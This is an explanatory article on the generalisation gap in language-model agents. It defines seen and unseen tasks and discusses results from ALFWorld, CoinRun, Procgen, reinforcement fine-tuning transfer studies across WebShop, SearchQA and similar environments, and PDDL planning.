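# The generalisation gap in language-model agents: measuring performance on seen and unseen tasks

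## Language-model agents and the classical generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is the difference between a learned system's performance on the tasks it was trained on and its performance on other tasks. A large gap is the usual sign of overfitting, in which a system learns details specific to its training examples and misses the patterns they share with new ones. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) illustrates this with multiplication. Someone who has memorised the tables can recall them quickly, while someone who has learned the method can also multiply numbers that are not in the tables.

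Researchers first defined the generalisation gap for systems that label examples, such as image classifiers, and then applied it to systems that act, such as programs that play video games. They now also use it for language-model agents, programs where a large language model (a neural network that predicts text) takes a series of actions to complete a task. The gap is still the score on seen tasks minus the score on unseen tasks. However, a task can influence an agent in more ways than it could influence an image classifier, and the two scores are easier to misinterpret.

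### One household task

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a text game of household chores that researchers still use to train and test agents. Each episode begins with a description of a room and an instruction. In an example from *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026), the agent stands in the middle of a room, sees an armchair, a coffee table and other things, and has to put a pillow in the armchair. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) gives another chore, "put a spraybottle on toilet", with a solution in four actions: go to cabinet 2, take the bottle, go to the toilet, and put the bottle there. Four actions are enough only if the agent already knows where the bottle is. It cannot see into closed cabinets, so it may have to search the room, opening things until it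 finds the bottle. After an invalid action, the only feedback is that nothing happens.

That chore is a *task instance*: one concrete problem with a starting state (this bathroom, with the bottle in that cabinet), an instruction and a way of scoring the outcome. The *environment* is the setting in which the agent acts, and it determines what the agent observes, which actions it can take and what rules apply. ALFWorld's environment describes the room in text and accepts a short list of commands such as go to, take, open, heat and clean. Its rules are those of a simple household, where a microwave heats a potato and a sink cleans it.

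The bottle is either on the toilet or not, but the score also depends on how many steps the agent is allowed. *EVOKE* (2026) counts an episode as a success if the game reports completion within 50 actions. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) stops each episode at 25 steps. An agent that needs 30 actions to put the bottle on the toilet passes under the first rule and fails under the second.

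*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) writes the *agent* as the sum of a language model and a *harness*. The language model turns text into more text. The harness is the code around it, which builds the prompt, picks the chosen action out of the model's answer, passes that action to the game, adds the game's reply to the history and calls the model again. In the ALFWorld set-up of *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, the harness starts with an instruction to write a thought and then an action in a fixed format, and at every turn it supplies the latest observation and a list of available actions. *Harness Engineering* (2026) defines the harness as everything except the model and traces the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026. Other writers call the harness a "scaffold".

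The two-part definition matters for measurement because, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes, testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together. The same model in two different harnesses is two agents, and their generalisation gaps may differ. Anthropic also distinguishes the outcome of an attempt from the record of what the agent wrote. A flight-booking agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

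### How tasks leave their mark

Five processes can fit an agent to tasks, and most agents have been through several of them.

*Pretraining* adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. That collection may include the test tasks or their solutions, which is one form of contamination.

*Supervised fine-tuning* further adjusts the weights so that the model imitates demonstrations of the desired behaviour. For ALFWorld, *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) made about 1,000 demonstrations, averaging 17 actions each, by replaying the game's hand-coded expert plans and keeping the runs that succeeded.

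In *reinforcement learning*, the agent attempts tasks itself, and training changes its weights to make actions that lead to reward more likely. The same study sampled 300 ALFWorld games for this stage and gave a reward of 1.0 for finishing the chore and smaller rewards for intermediate steps, such as picking something up.

*In-context learning* adapts a model through examples or experience in its prompt, without changing its weights. *ReAct* (2022) put worked solutions of ALFWorld training games into a language model's prompt, and its best trial had an average success rate of 71% on the test games. BUTLER, an agent Shridhar and colleagues had trained specifically for ALFWorld, solved 37%.

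Finally, people or programs can *tune the harness*, changing prompts, tools or control code based on results on some set of tasks. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* runs a component called the reflector on batches of games from ALFWorld's training split and reserves the validation split for scoring.

A task counts as *seen* if information about it could have influenced the agent by any of these routes before scoring, and as *unseen* otherwise. *Held-out* tasks are kept out of training, tuning and selection and used only for scoring. Descriptions of a task as seen or unseen need to specify the route, because a game that was absent from reinforcement learning but appears in the prompt as a worked example is unseen by one route and seen by another. Older definitions of the gap could omit the route because the systems they described usually learned by one process from one known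 set of examples.

### From loss to score

In supervised learning, a predictor $f$ learns from pairs of inputs and correct answers, for example photographs and the names of the animals in them. A loss function $\ell$ assigns a penalty to each wrong answer. The *population risk* is the expected loss over the whole distribution $D$ from which examples come. The *empirical risk* is the average loss over the $n$ examples in the training set. The generalisation gap is the first minus the second:

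$$\text{gap}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\ell(f(x),y)] \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

A classifier that mislabels 2% of its training photographs and 9% of photographs in general has a generalisation gap of 7 percentage points. Researchers estimate the second figure, the population risk, from a held-out test set, because computing it exactly would require every possible photograph. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses this estimate in its definition of the gap, which is test loss minus training loss.

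The generalisation gap arises because training searches for a predictor that does well on particular examples, so its loss on those examples tends to be lower than its population risk. If the predictor were fixed before the examples were drawn, its average loss on them would sometimes be above the population risk and sometimes below it, and the difference would average to zero over many draws. In the extreme case, as Lyle notes, neural networks of recent size can memorise a training set with randomly assigned labels. Training loss then falls towards zero although there is nothing to learn, and the network can only guess on new examples.

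Reinforcement learning has no correct answers to compare with. It has a *policy* $\pi$, the rule by which the agent chooses actions, and a *return*, the total reward the agent collects in an episode. Write $J_i(\pi)$ for the expected return in training environment $i$. The gap is the average return on the training environments minus the expected return on the test environments:

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i(\pi) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\,[J(\pi)]$$

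In *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Irpan and Song (2019) calculate the second term of the gap over the entire distribution from which the training environments came. Kirk and colleagues allow any set of test environments, which need not resemble the training ones. In ALFWorld, if the only reward is 1 for a finished chore and 0 otherwise, expected return is the success rate, so the gap is the success rate on seen games minus the success rate on unseen ones.

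The order of subtraction is reversed because loss falls as performance improves, while reward rises. For the classifier above, test loss minus training loss is 9% − 2% = 7 points. Scored by accuracy, the same classifier gets 98% on its training photographs and 91% on others, so training score minus test score is also 7 points. Under both conventions, a positive gap means worse performance on unseen material. Some papers, such as *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019), use the absolute value, which suits a mathematical bound but hides the direction of the difference.

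A more substantial difference is that in reinforcement learning, as Wang and colleagues stress, the policy helps to determine its own data, whereas in supervised learning the photographs stay the same whatever the classifier does. An agent that goes to the wrong cabinet first reads different observations from one that goes to the right cabinet, so a small error early in an unseen room can lead the agent into situations it never met in training.

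### Same population or a different one

Irpan and Song separate two sources of error that a single number can combine. *Out-of-sample* error arises when the test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks but were not in the training set. *Out-of-distribution* error arises when the test tasks come from a different distribution, which is called distribution shift. An agent that has practised in a hundred kitchens from one builder faces out-of-sample error in that builder's next kitchen and out-of-distribution error in a ship's galley.

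ALFWorld, by Shridhar and colleagues, provides 3,553 training games and two held-out evaluation sets. The 140 games in the "seen" set take place in rooms that the training games also use, but with objects in different places and quantities. The 134 games in the "unseen" set take place in new rooms with different layouts. The names are easy to misread, because "seen" refers to the rooms and the agent has not trained on the games in either set. The difference between the seen and unseen scores therefore measures the drop in performance from familiar rooms to new ones, but not any drop from the training games to new games in familiar rooms.

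In the original experiments, Shridhar and colleagues trained a version of BUTLER only on pick-and-place chores. When it chose its actions greedily, taking the most likely word each time, it solved 54% of its training games, 43% of new games in known rooms and 33% of games in new rooms. Of the 21-point gap between training games and games in new rooms, 11 points were already present for new games in known rooms.

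Their headline agent, BUTLER, shows how easily subtracting one score from another can mislead. Trained on all six types of chore, it scored 16% on training games, 40% on the seen set and 37% on the unseen set, an apparent gap (training minus unseen) of minus 21 points. This doesn't show that the agent was better at unfamiliar games, because it used beam search, a procedure that proposes alternative commands after one fails, on the seen and unseen sets but not on the training games. Without beam search on any of the sets, the scores were 16%, 19% and 22%.

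Even that like-for-like result is slightly negative, which could reflect a difference in difficulty. Kirk and colleagues warn that once the two populations differ, the test tasks may be easier or harder than the training tasks, so a gap of zero does not establish perfect generalisation. The mix of chores in ALFWorld's two evaluation sets can produce this effect. An agent that solved every chore except those requiring two objects would solve 116 of the 140 games in known rooms (82.9%) and 117 of the 134 in new rooms (87.3%). It would score more than four points higher in new rooms because that set contains a smaller share of two-object chores.

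Today's agents score close to the maximum on the benchmark. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 97.7% on the unseen set for an agent trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Training methods still differ in how much the success rate falls in new rooms. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) reports almost no change for one agent and a noticeable drop for another. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) points out that both evaluation sets contain only the six types of chore in the training set. Whether trained language-model agents can also handle other types of task or other environments is a separate and harder question.

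### CoinRun: a gap that closes

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) contains the clearest early measurement of the gap in that field. Cobbe and colleagues objected that researchers commonly trained and tested game-playing agents on the same levels, which cannot reveal overfitting. To measure the gap, they built CoinRun, a video game that generates each level from a number called a seed, so the supply of new levels is practically unlimited. The agent starts at the far left and must reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills it, and the coin is the only reward.

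Cobbe and colleagues varied only the number of levels available for training. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, plus one agent that got a new level in every episode. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps and then played test levels with no further change to its weights. They averaged each score over 10,000 episodes and repeated the whole procedure five times with new training sets. They ran the experiment with two neural networks that take the screen image as input: Nature-CNN, which is small and has three convolutional layers, and the deeper IMPALA-CNN. The table lists selected scores as percentages, with the gaps calculated in percentage points.

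| Training levels | IMPALA: training | IMPALA: test | Gap | Nature: training | Nature: test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.39 | 66.58 | 32.81 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 32.66 |
| 500 | 99.16 | 80.25 | 18.91 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 27.31 |
| 2,000 | 97.82 | 90.92 | 6.90 | 92.65 | 75.60 | 17.05 |
| 4,000 | 97.70 | 95.87 | 1.83 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 11.83 |
| 16,000 | 98.04 | 97.77 | 0.27 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 1.66 |
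| Unlimited | 98.11 | 98.29 | −0.18 | 90.87 | 90.04 | 0.83 |

With 100 training levels, the IMPALA agent scores almost perfectly on those levels but fails a third of the new ones. With 16,000, the gap between its training and test scores is about a quarter of a point. The gap narrows almost entirely because the test score rises by 31 points, while the training score falls by little more than one. The smaller network's gap also shrinks by 31 points between the first row and the fifth, but 10 of those points come from worse performance on the training levels.

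Researchers have disagreed about whether this counts as out-of-sample error. Cobbe and colleagues draw training and test levels from the same generator, which fits the definition. Wang and colleagues nevertheless class CoinRun's gap as mostly "external" error, their term for the effect of a changed environment. The two descriptions differ over what counts as one sample. If the sample is an episode, an agent trained on 100 levels is trained in an environment made up of those levels and tested in a different one made up of billions. If the sample is a level, the training and test sets are draws from one population. The second reading explains the table better, because more draws from a population should close an out-of-sample gap, as they do here. More training data might not close an external gap in the same way. For example, training in any number of suburban kitchens might not prepare an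 agent for the galley.

### Why more levels help

An agent can earn a high training score in CoinRun by learning to play the game or by learning what to do in each training level. The second strategy becomes less useful as the number of training levels grows. The agent with unlimited levels met about two million of them in its 256 million steps, one per episode. If the other agents' episodes were about as long, an agent with 100 levels replayed each about 20,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels replayed each about 125 times. A rule that works in only one level helps in about one episode in 100 with the smaller set but only one in 16,000 with the larger, so training on the larger set favours whatever works across many levels.

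Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning*, show the mechanism in a small maze. The agent sees only the squares next to it, and in every level a trail of pale green tiles leads to the goal. One training level also has a quicker route. An agent can score perfectly in training by recognising each level from its first view and replaying the best route for it. If a new maze has the same first view as the level with the quicker route, this agent mistakes the maze for that level and tries to follow a route that does not exist. An agent that had learned to follow the green tiles would reach the goal.

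The same authors connect this to a mathematical limit on the gap, which Bertran and colleagues derived in 2020:

$$\text{gap}(\pi) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\times \mathrm{MI}(L,\pi)}$$

Here $|L|$ is the number of training levels, and $D$ sets the scale of the rewards, with returns lying between $-D/2$ and $D/2$. $\mathrm{MI}(L,\pi)$ is the mutual information between the policy and the identities of the levels, which measures how much level-specific knowledge the policy holds. If the mutual information stayed constant, four times as many levels would halve the upper bound on the gap. An agent whose behaviour did not depend on which levels it had trained on would have no gap. Because the formula gives only an upper bound, a high value does not prove that the gap is large. But when Garcin and colleagues estimated the mutual information from the inner workings of agents across 16 games,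 higher values were associated with larger gaps.

The number of training levels needed to close the gap depends on the game. On randomly generated mazes, Cobbe and colleagues still measured a gap of nearly 12 points with 16,000 training levels, where CoinRun's had nearly disappeared. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to Procgen, a suite of 16 generated games that includes CoinRun, and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many of the games, the training score also rose once the set of levels grew past a certain size, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set is usually harder to fit. The researchers' explanation is that easy levels in a varied set teach skills that help with the hard ones, so the agent generalises within its training set as well as beyond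 it.

None of these counts transfers directly to language-model agents. CoinRun's networks learned to play from scratch, with no prior information about coins or obstacles, whereas a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about kitchens before it is used in ALFWorld. The older, specially trained BUTLER agent does show the classical generalisation gap in ALFWorld. Shridhar and colleagues found that, with few training games, it quickly reached high training scores but solved none of the evaluation games.

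### Why the gap needs both scores beside it

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 seen and 100 unseen household chores. Agent A completes 95 of the seen chores and 75 of the unseen ones, a gap of 20 points. Agent B completes 50 and 45, a gap of 5. Anyone who chose the agent with the smaller gap would pick B, which completes 30 fewer unseen chores than A.

The CoinRun table contains a real pair of this kind. The IMPALA agent trained on 2,000 levels has a gap of 6.90 points and scores 90.92% on test levels. The Nature agent trained on 16,000 levels has a gap of only 1.66 points but scores 87.58%. The IMPALA agent does better on new levels even though its gap is about four times as large and it trained on an eighth as many levels.

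A small generalisation gap does not by itself show that an agent is skilled. Kirk and colleagues observe that a policy which acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero, because it does equally badly on every task. Cobbe and colleagues found something close to this when they trained agents on 500 levels of each Procgen game. Most games showed heavy overfitting, but some had a fairly small gap only because both the training and the test scores were poor, so ranking the games by gap would have placed these among the successes.

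Methods designed to reduce the gap can also make agents worse at unseen levels. Garcin and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which level an agent should practise next. Choosing levels to minimise the mutual information in the formula above reduced the gap more than any other method they tried, but training performance fell by more than the gap did. They point out that destroying all the information in the training data would reduce the gap to zero.

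The training score alone is just as misleading. In another Procgen experiment, Cobbe and colleagues gave agents the same levels in the same order every time, much as older benchmarks did. Most agents became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. When the levels came in random order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the games in general.

The unseen score is more useful on its own than the seen score, since it is usually what a user cares about. But agents with the same unseen score can fail for different reasons, and both scores are needed to tell these cases apart. An agent that completes 75% of both seen and unseen chores has not mastered the chores, and more practice or a stronger model might help. An agent that completes 95% of seen chores but 75% of unseen ones can do most of what it was trained to do but loses part of that ability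 on new tasks, which suggests a need for more varied training tasks.

Kirk and colleagues make a case for sometimes preferring the smaller gap. Benchmark games are often very unlike the problems for which people eventually want an agent, so someone choosing a training method for a new problem might accept a lower benchmark score in exchange for a smaller gap, as some assurance that performance in use will stay close to performance in training. This argument concerns the choice of a method for a new problem, so it gives no reason to prefer agent B to agent A once both are trained for the chores. It also assumes that a method's gap on one problem predicts its gap on another, which the difference between CoinRun and the random mazes makes doubtful. Kirk and colleagues put test performance first and use the gap as a supplement, to break ties between methods with very similar test scores and for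 cases in which predictable performance matters more than high average performance.

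## How far the unseen task lies from the training tasks

An agent trained on household chores might be tested in an unfamiliar kitchen, or on a website where it has to order a kettle. Both tasks are unseen, but the website task is much further from the training tasks, and a gap measured in new kitchens does not predict the gap on websites. For agents with trained weights, most of the tasks researchers test fall into four levels of distance. The examples in the table assume that the agent trained on ALFWorld's simpler chores.

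| Step | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New instance | The starting state and the details of the goal | The same kind of chore in another room |
| Harder instance | The number of steps or the amount of searching, under the same rules | Finding two hidden objects and moving both |
| New environment or interface | The observations, actions or rules | A simulated laboratory, or the same house with every command renamed |
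| New domain | The kind of work and the knowledge it requires | Buying goods from a website |

The order is only rough. Renaming commands can reduce an agent's performance more than giving it a much harder task, and a new environment often also means a new domain.

Researchers also use the same words for different steps. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trains search agents in an invented world and tests them in a freshly generated one, which it calls an unseen environment. Only the facts change, not the tools or rules, so in the table's terms this is a new instance. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats a move from Amazon to eBay as in-domain and keeps "cross-domain" for tasks with substantially different tools, states or goals. *MemCo* (2026) calls an environment unseen if the agent under test has gathered no experience there, even when other agents have added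 their experience of it to a shared memory. By the definition in the previous section, an agent that can read that memory has seen the environment.

### Matching the held-out set to the claim

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Agents That Matter* that the more general the ability a benchmark is meant to measure, the more its held-out tasks should differ from the training tasks. They sort 17 agent benchmarks into four levels of generality and name the held-out set that each level requires.

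| Level of generality | What the benchmark measures | What it should hold out | Benchmarks that comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | One task under fixed conditions, such as US grade-school maths problems | New samples from the same distribution | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | One task under changing conditions, such as booking flights on a site that may change its layout | Samples from a different distribution | 3 of 6 |
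| Domain-general | Any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Fully general | Tasks in several domains | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

The first level requires only new instances. The second requires a change of distribution, such as a harder instance or a redesigned interface. PPNL, a path-planning benchmark, includes tests with different grid sizes and numbers of obstacles, and the agent for WebShop, a simulated online shop, was also tested on amazon.com. Mind2Web, a collection of web tasks, was the only domain-general benchmark to meet the requirement for its level, because it holds out two entire categories of website.

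Kapoor and colleagues classed ALFWorld as domain-general, but its held-out games add no new types of chore, so it did not meet their standard for that class. They suggest keeping some types of chore out of training. The existing held-out games would be adequate for a narrower claim, that an agent can do familiar chores in unfamiliar rooms.

Five of the 17 benchmarks had a suitable held-out set, five had one at the wrong level and seven had none. The count involves some guesswork, because many developers had not said how general their benchmark was supposed to be. It is also lenient, because Kapoor and colleagues counted a benchmark as having a suitable set if its developers said they intended to create one.

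There seems to be no later count using the same criteria, but practice has changed in some recent work. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) generates new cases from a private seed for each of its 41 problem families, so no agent can have met them in training. All three agents it tested scored at least as well on the new cases as on the public ones; OpenAI's Codex, for example, averaged 0.995 against 0.973. This is good evidence against memorised answers, but the new cases come from the same families as the public ones. *Connect the Dots* (2026) goes further and tests the same trained agent on harder instances, such as larger maps, and on domains absent from its training.

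Other evaluations have changed little. *MemCo* and *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* still use ALFWorld's new rooms as their more distant test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that 11 of the 13 agents on HAL, a public leaderboard, had results on only one benchmark, so the leaderboard does not show how those 11 perform in a second environment.

### New and harder instances

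Trained agents usually cope well with the first two steps. In *PhantomEnvironments*, search agents did as well in a new fictional world as in the one they had trained in, at every level of question difficulty. They scored slightly lower in a world ten times larger, where searches returned more irrelevant material.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested the same two language models on both harder instances and new environments. The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (3B and 7B). The researchers trained both with reinforcement fine-tuning, which is reinforcement learning applied to an already trained language model. Their algorithm, GRPO, compared eight attempts at each training task.

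The experiments used five environments:

- In WebShop, the agent searches and clicks through a simulated shop to find a product that fits a description.
- In SearchQA, it answers questions with the help of a search engine.
- In TextCraft, it makes items by following recipes from the game Minecraft.
- In ALFWorld, it does household chores.
- In BabyAI, it moves through a grid of rooms and follows instructions such as "go to the yellow ball".

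Each environment had its own test tasks, from 90 in BabyAI to 400 in SearchQA, and every score is an average over eight attempts per task. WebShop and BabyAI give partial credit, so the scores are points out of 100 and not always success rates.

Xi and colleagues divided the tasks in each environment into easy and hard ones according to how well the untrained 7B model did on them, then trained on one half and tested on both. Training the 7B model on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

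The gain shows that training on easy tasks helped with hard ones, but not how much better the agent would have done if it had trained on the hard tasks. An agent that did so scored 81.4 on hard WebShop tasks, about 4 points higher than the agent trained only on easy tasks. In the other four environments, the same gap for the 7B model was between 2 and 10 points.

Subtracting the hard score from the easy score overstates the generalisation gap. After training on easy TextCraft tasks, the 7B model scored 98.2 on easy tasks and 47.4 on hard ones, a difference of about 51 points. But the model trained on hard tasks scored only 57.3 on them, so about 41 of the 51 points reflect the difficulty of the tasks and 10 reflect the lack of training on hard tasks.

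### Training in one environment and testing in five

In their second experiment, Xi and colleagues trained each model in a single environment and tested it in all five. They compared each score with the same model's score before training. The *held-in gain* is the improvement in the environment the agent trained in, and the *held-out gain* is the average improvement in the other four.

| Training environment | 3B: held-in gain | 3B: held-out gain | 7B: held-in gain | 7B: held-out gain |
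|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.56 | +6.29 | +57.91 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA | +18.13 | +4.69 | +14.93 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | +59.38 | −0.66 | +47.25 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld | +78.62 | +4.91 | +65.44 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI | +24.72 | +1.40 | +21.79 | −3.23 |

On average, the 3B model gained 51 points in the environments it was trained in and 3.3 points in new ones. For the 7B model, the gains were 41 and 3.4 points. The test tasks in the training environments were also outside the training set, so the table compares two distances from training, new tasks in familiar environments and tasks in new environments.

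The average changes are small, but some individual changes are large, in both directions. The two models, five training environments and four other test environments make 40 combinations, and the score rose in 28 of them and fell in 12. The largest rise and the largest fall both came from the 7B model on WebShop, where training in SearchQA raised its score by 18.5 points and training in BabyAI lowered it by 18.3. The first version of the study described transfer to unseen environments as "weaker". A later version, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, describes it as "unstable", which fits these results better.

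A change in how the model searched may explain the large gain. Before training, the model tended to paste the whole shopping instruction into the search box and then pick irrelevant products. After training on SearchQA, it searched for the key details and read the results more selectively. Both environments reward good searching, so the skill carried over.

The 7B model lost an average of 3.23 points after training on BabyAI because its WebShop score fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Its SearchQA score fell by less than 2 points, and its TextCraft and ALFWorld scores rose slightly. Without WebShop, the average would have risen by 1.8 points. A held-out average can therefore depend heavily on which environments the researchers include.

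Training in a second environment largely removed the gap there, with little loss of performance in the first. The 7B model trained on WebShop and then on TextCraft scored 82.50 in TextCraft and 86.32 in WebShop, almost the same as its WebShop score before the TextCraft training. Scores in environments outside the training pair remained unpredictable and varied even with the order of training. After training on BabyAI and then SearchQA, the model scored 40.63 in TextCraft; in the reverse order it scored 25.00, worse than the untrained model's 33.63.

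Xi and colleagues acknowledge that these results come from one family of fairly small models, one training algorithm and largely default settings. The results do not establish how well larger models would transfer to unseen tasks.

### Why the untrained score is needed

Differences in difficulty can distort comparisons between environments, as they can between ALFWorld's two evaluation sets, but the untrained model's scores make it possible to separate them from the effect of training. Let $S_k(\pi)$ be an agent's score in environment $k$, $\pi_0$ the untrained agent, $\pi_i$ the agent trained in environment $i$, and $m$ the number of other environments. Then

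$$G_{\text{in}} = S_i(\pi_i) - S_i(\pi_0), \qquad G_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j \neq i}\left[S_j(\pi_i) - S_j(\pi_0)\right]$$

The 3B model trained on ALFWorld shows the difference this makes.

| | ALFWorld | Average of the other four | ALFWorld minus the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.19 | 28.82 | −15.63 |
| Trained on ALFWorld | 91.81 | 33.73 | 58.08 |
| Gain | +78.62 | +4.91 | 73.71 |

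The trained model's raw gap is about 58 points in favour of ALFWorld. Before training, the model scored 15.6 points lower on ALFWorld than elsewhere, so training raised its ALFWorld score by 73.7 points more than its score elsewhere. This difference equals the held-in gain minus the held-out gain.

For the 3B model trained on BabyAI, correcting for the untrained model's scores narrows the gap instead of widening it. The trained model scored 86.55 in BabyAI and an average of 18.06 elsewhere, a raw gap of 68.5 points. But the untrained model already scored 45.2 points higher in BabyAI than elsewhere, so training added only 23.3 points to the gap. Ranking the two agents by raw gap would make the BabyAI agent look more specialised, although training specialised the ALFWorld agent far more.

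The corrected figure is also imperfect, because a high starting score leaves little room to improve. The untrained 3B model scored 61.83 in BabyAI and could gain at most 38 points there, compared with 87 in ALFWorld. This ceiling may explain part of the difference between 23.3 and 73.7.

### Which training environments transfer

Liu and colleagues asked what makes some environments better preparation for unknown tasks than others. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. The environments were WebShop; ALFWorld; SciWorld, a simulated laboratory with chores similar to ALFWorld's; and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target on a grid.

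The untrained model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so reinforcement learning had almost no successes to reward. Liu and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on its own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. Reinforcement learning from this starting point lowered the success rate in every held-out environment, whichever environment the agent trained in. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with two properties of each training environment.

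| Training environment | Held-in gain | Average held-out change | Characters per observation | Average steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | +20.2 | −2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | −3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | −4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | −6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

Liu and colleagues propose that agents transfer better after training in environments that require reading a lot of information and making long plans. They measured the amount of information by the length of the observations, and the length of plans by the number of steps per attempt, counting every failure as 50 steps. SciWorld and Sokoban are fairly high on both measures, while WebShop has short plans and ALFWorld has short observations. Realism mattered less. Agents trained in Sokoban did better in SciWorld's simulated laboratory than agents trained in ALFWorld, even though ALFWorld's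 household chores look much more like laboratory work.

The loss may instead come from specialisation, since in the same table, the agent with the largest held-in gain also had the largest held-out loss. To test this, Liu and colleagues doubled the training in Sokoban, which raised the held-in gain to 68.4 points and the average held-out loss to 4.7 points. That loss is still smaller than ALFWorld's, despite the larger held-in gain, but no smaller than WebShop's. Specialisation therefore explains some of the loss but not all of it.

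They also changed one property directly by adding irrelevant text, such as a remark that the wall is blue, to the observations in about half of the training attempts. From the same fine-tuned starting point, this raised the average held-out score by 7% after training in ALFWorld, 33% after WebShop and 6% after Sokoban. But in runs that began from a model not trained on the demonstrations, scores in Sokoban fell when the training observations contained extra text. The experiment supports the idea that practice at ignoring irrelevant detail helps, but it did not test the effect of plan length.

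An agent trained in ALFWorld with text reasoning before each action had a success rate of 30.5% in WebShop, compared with 1.0% for an agent trained without it. Held-in scores would not have shown this benefit. In one of the comparisons, the agent without reasoning did slightly better in ALFWorld, 77% against 73%.

Liu and colleagues call their evidence "indicative rather than conclusive" because it rests on four environments. The model they started from had also already been fine-tuned on three of the four, so a fall in those three is partly the loss of something it had recently learned. Sokoban was the only environment not used in that fine-tuning, and the success rate there also fell, from 14.1% to between 9% and 12%. Differences in this earlier fine-tuning may also help to explain why Xi and colleagues found small average gains where Liu and colleagues found losses.

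Training in many environments appears to do more than careful selection of one. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that extra tasks in a fixed environment improve performance under one set of rules, and that agents learn to adapt only when the rules themselves vary. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, put numbers on this. They varied separately how many worlds (such as apps or code repositories), how many environment structures (such as sets of tools) and how many attempts per task went into training. For each, they fitted the curve

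$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty$$

where $L$ is the negative logarithm of the success rate on held-out tasks, $D$ is the quantity varied and $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of it removes. A larger $\alpha$ means faster improvement. It was 0.44 for new worlds, 0.28 for new structures and about 0.11 for repeated attempts. Doubling the number of worlds therefore removes about 26% of the reducible loss, against 18% for structures and 7% for attempts. Changing only the seed or starting state gave an exponent of 0.07, or 5%. In CoinRun, by contrast, new seeds were enough to close the gap, because the test levels differed from the training levels only in their seeds.

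Other results support this, with larger gains on held-out tasks than training in a single environment produced. *Agent-World* (2026) raised the average score on four test domains from 18.4% to 38.5% by increasing the number of training environments from zero to 1,978, though the score rose more slowly after the first 500. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports gains of 7.8 and 9.8 points on two tool-use benchmarks after training on about 2,000 tasks in synthetic environments. The number of environments is only part of the explanation. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) discarded more than 70% of an existing collection of environments, improved the programs that check whether a task is complete, and achieved better generalisation than with the full collection.

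### No valid plans in two new domains

The largest drop comes from automated planning. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write plans in PDDL, a formal language for describing objects, actions and goals. A planning domain is a set of actions and rules, such as those for stacking blocks or running a ferry, so the unseen domains are closer to new environments as defined above. They use the same notation as the training domains.

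Belcamino and colleagues trained a model on data from a collection of 40,000 problems with valid plans, spread over ten domains. On 1,000 new problems from the same domains, 82.9% of the model's plans were valid. On 500 problems from two other domains, Rover and Briefcase, none were. The researchers then tried reinforcement learning, with a reward from a program that checks plans. After this training, the model scored 78.1% in the original domains and still zero in the other two.

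Some of what the model learned transferred to the new domains, even though it scored zero there. Its plans were mostly in correct PDDL and seldom used an action before its preconditions were met. They failed because they repeated actions in a loop or included steps that led no closer to the goal. A plan earns credit only if it reaches the goal, so the score leaves out the parts that the model got right.

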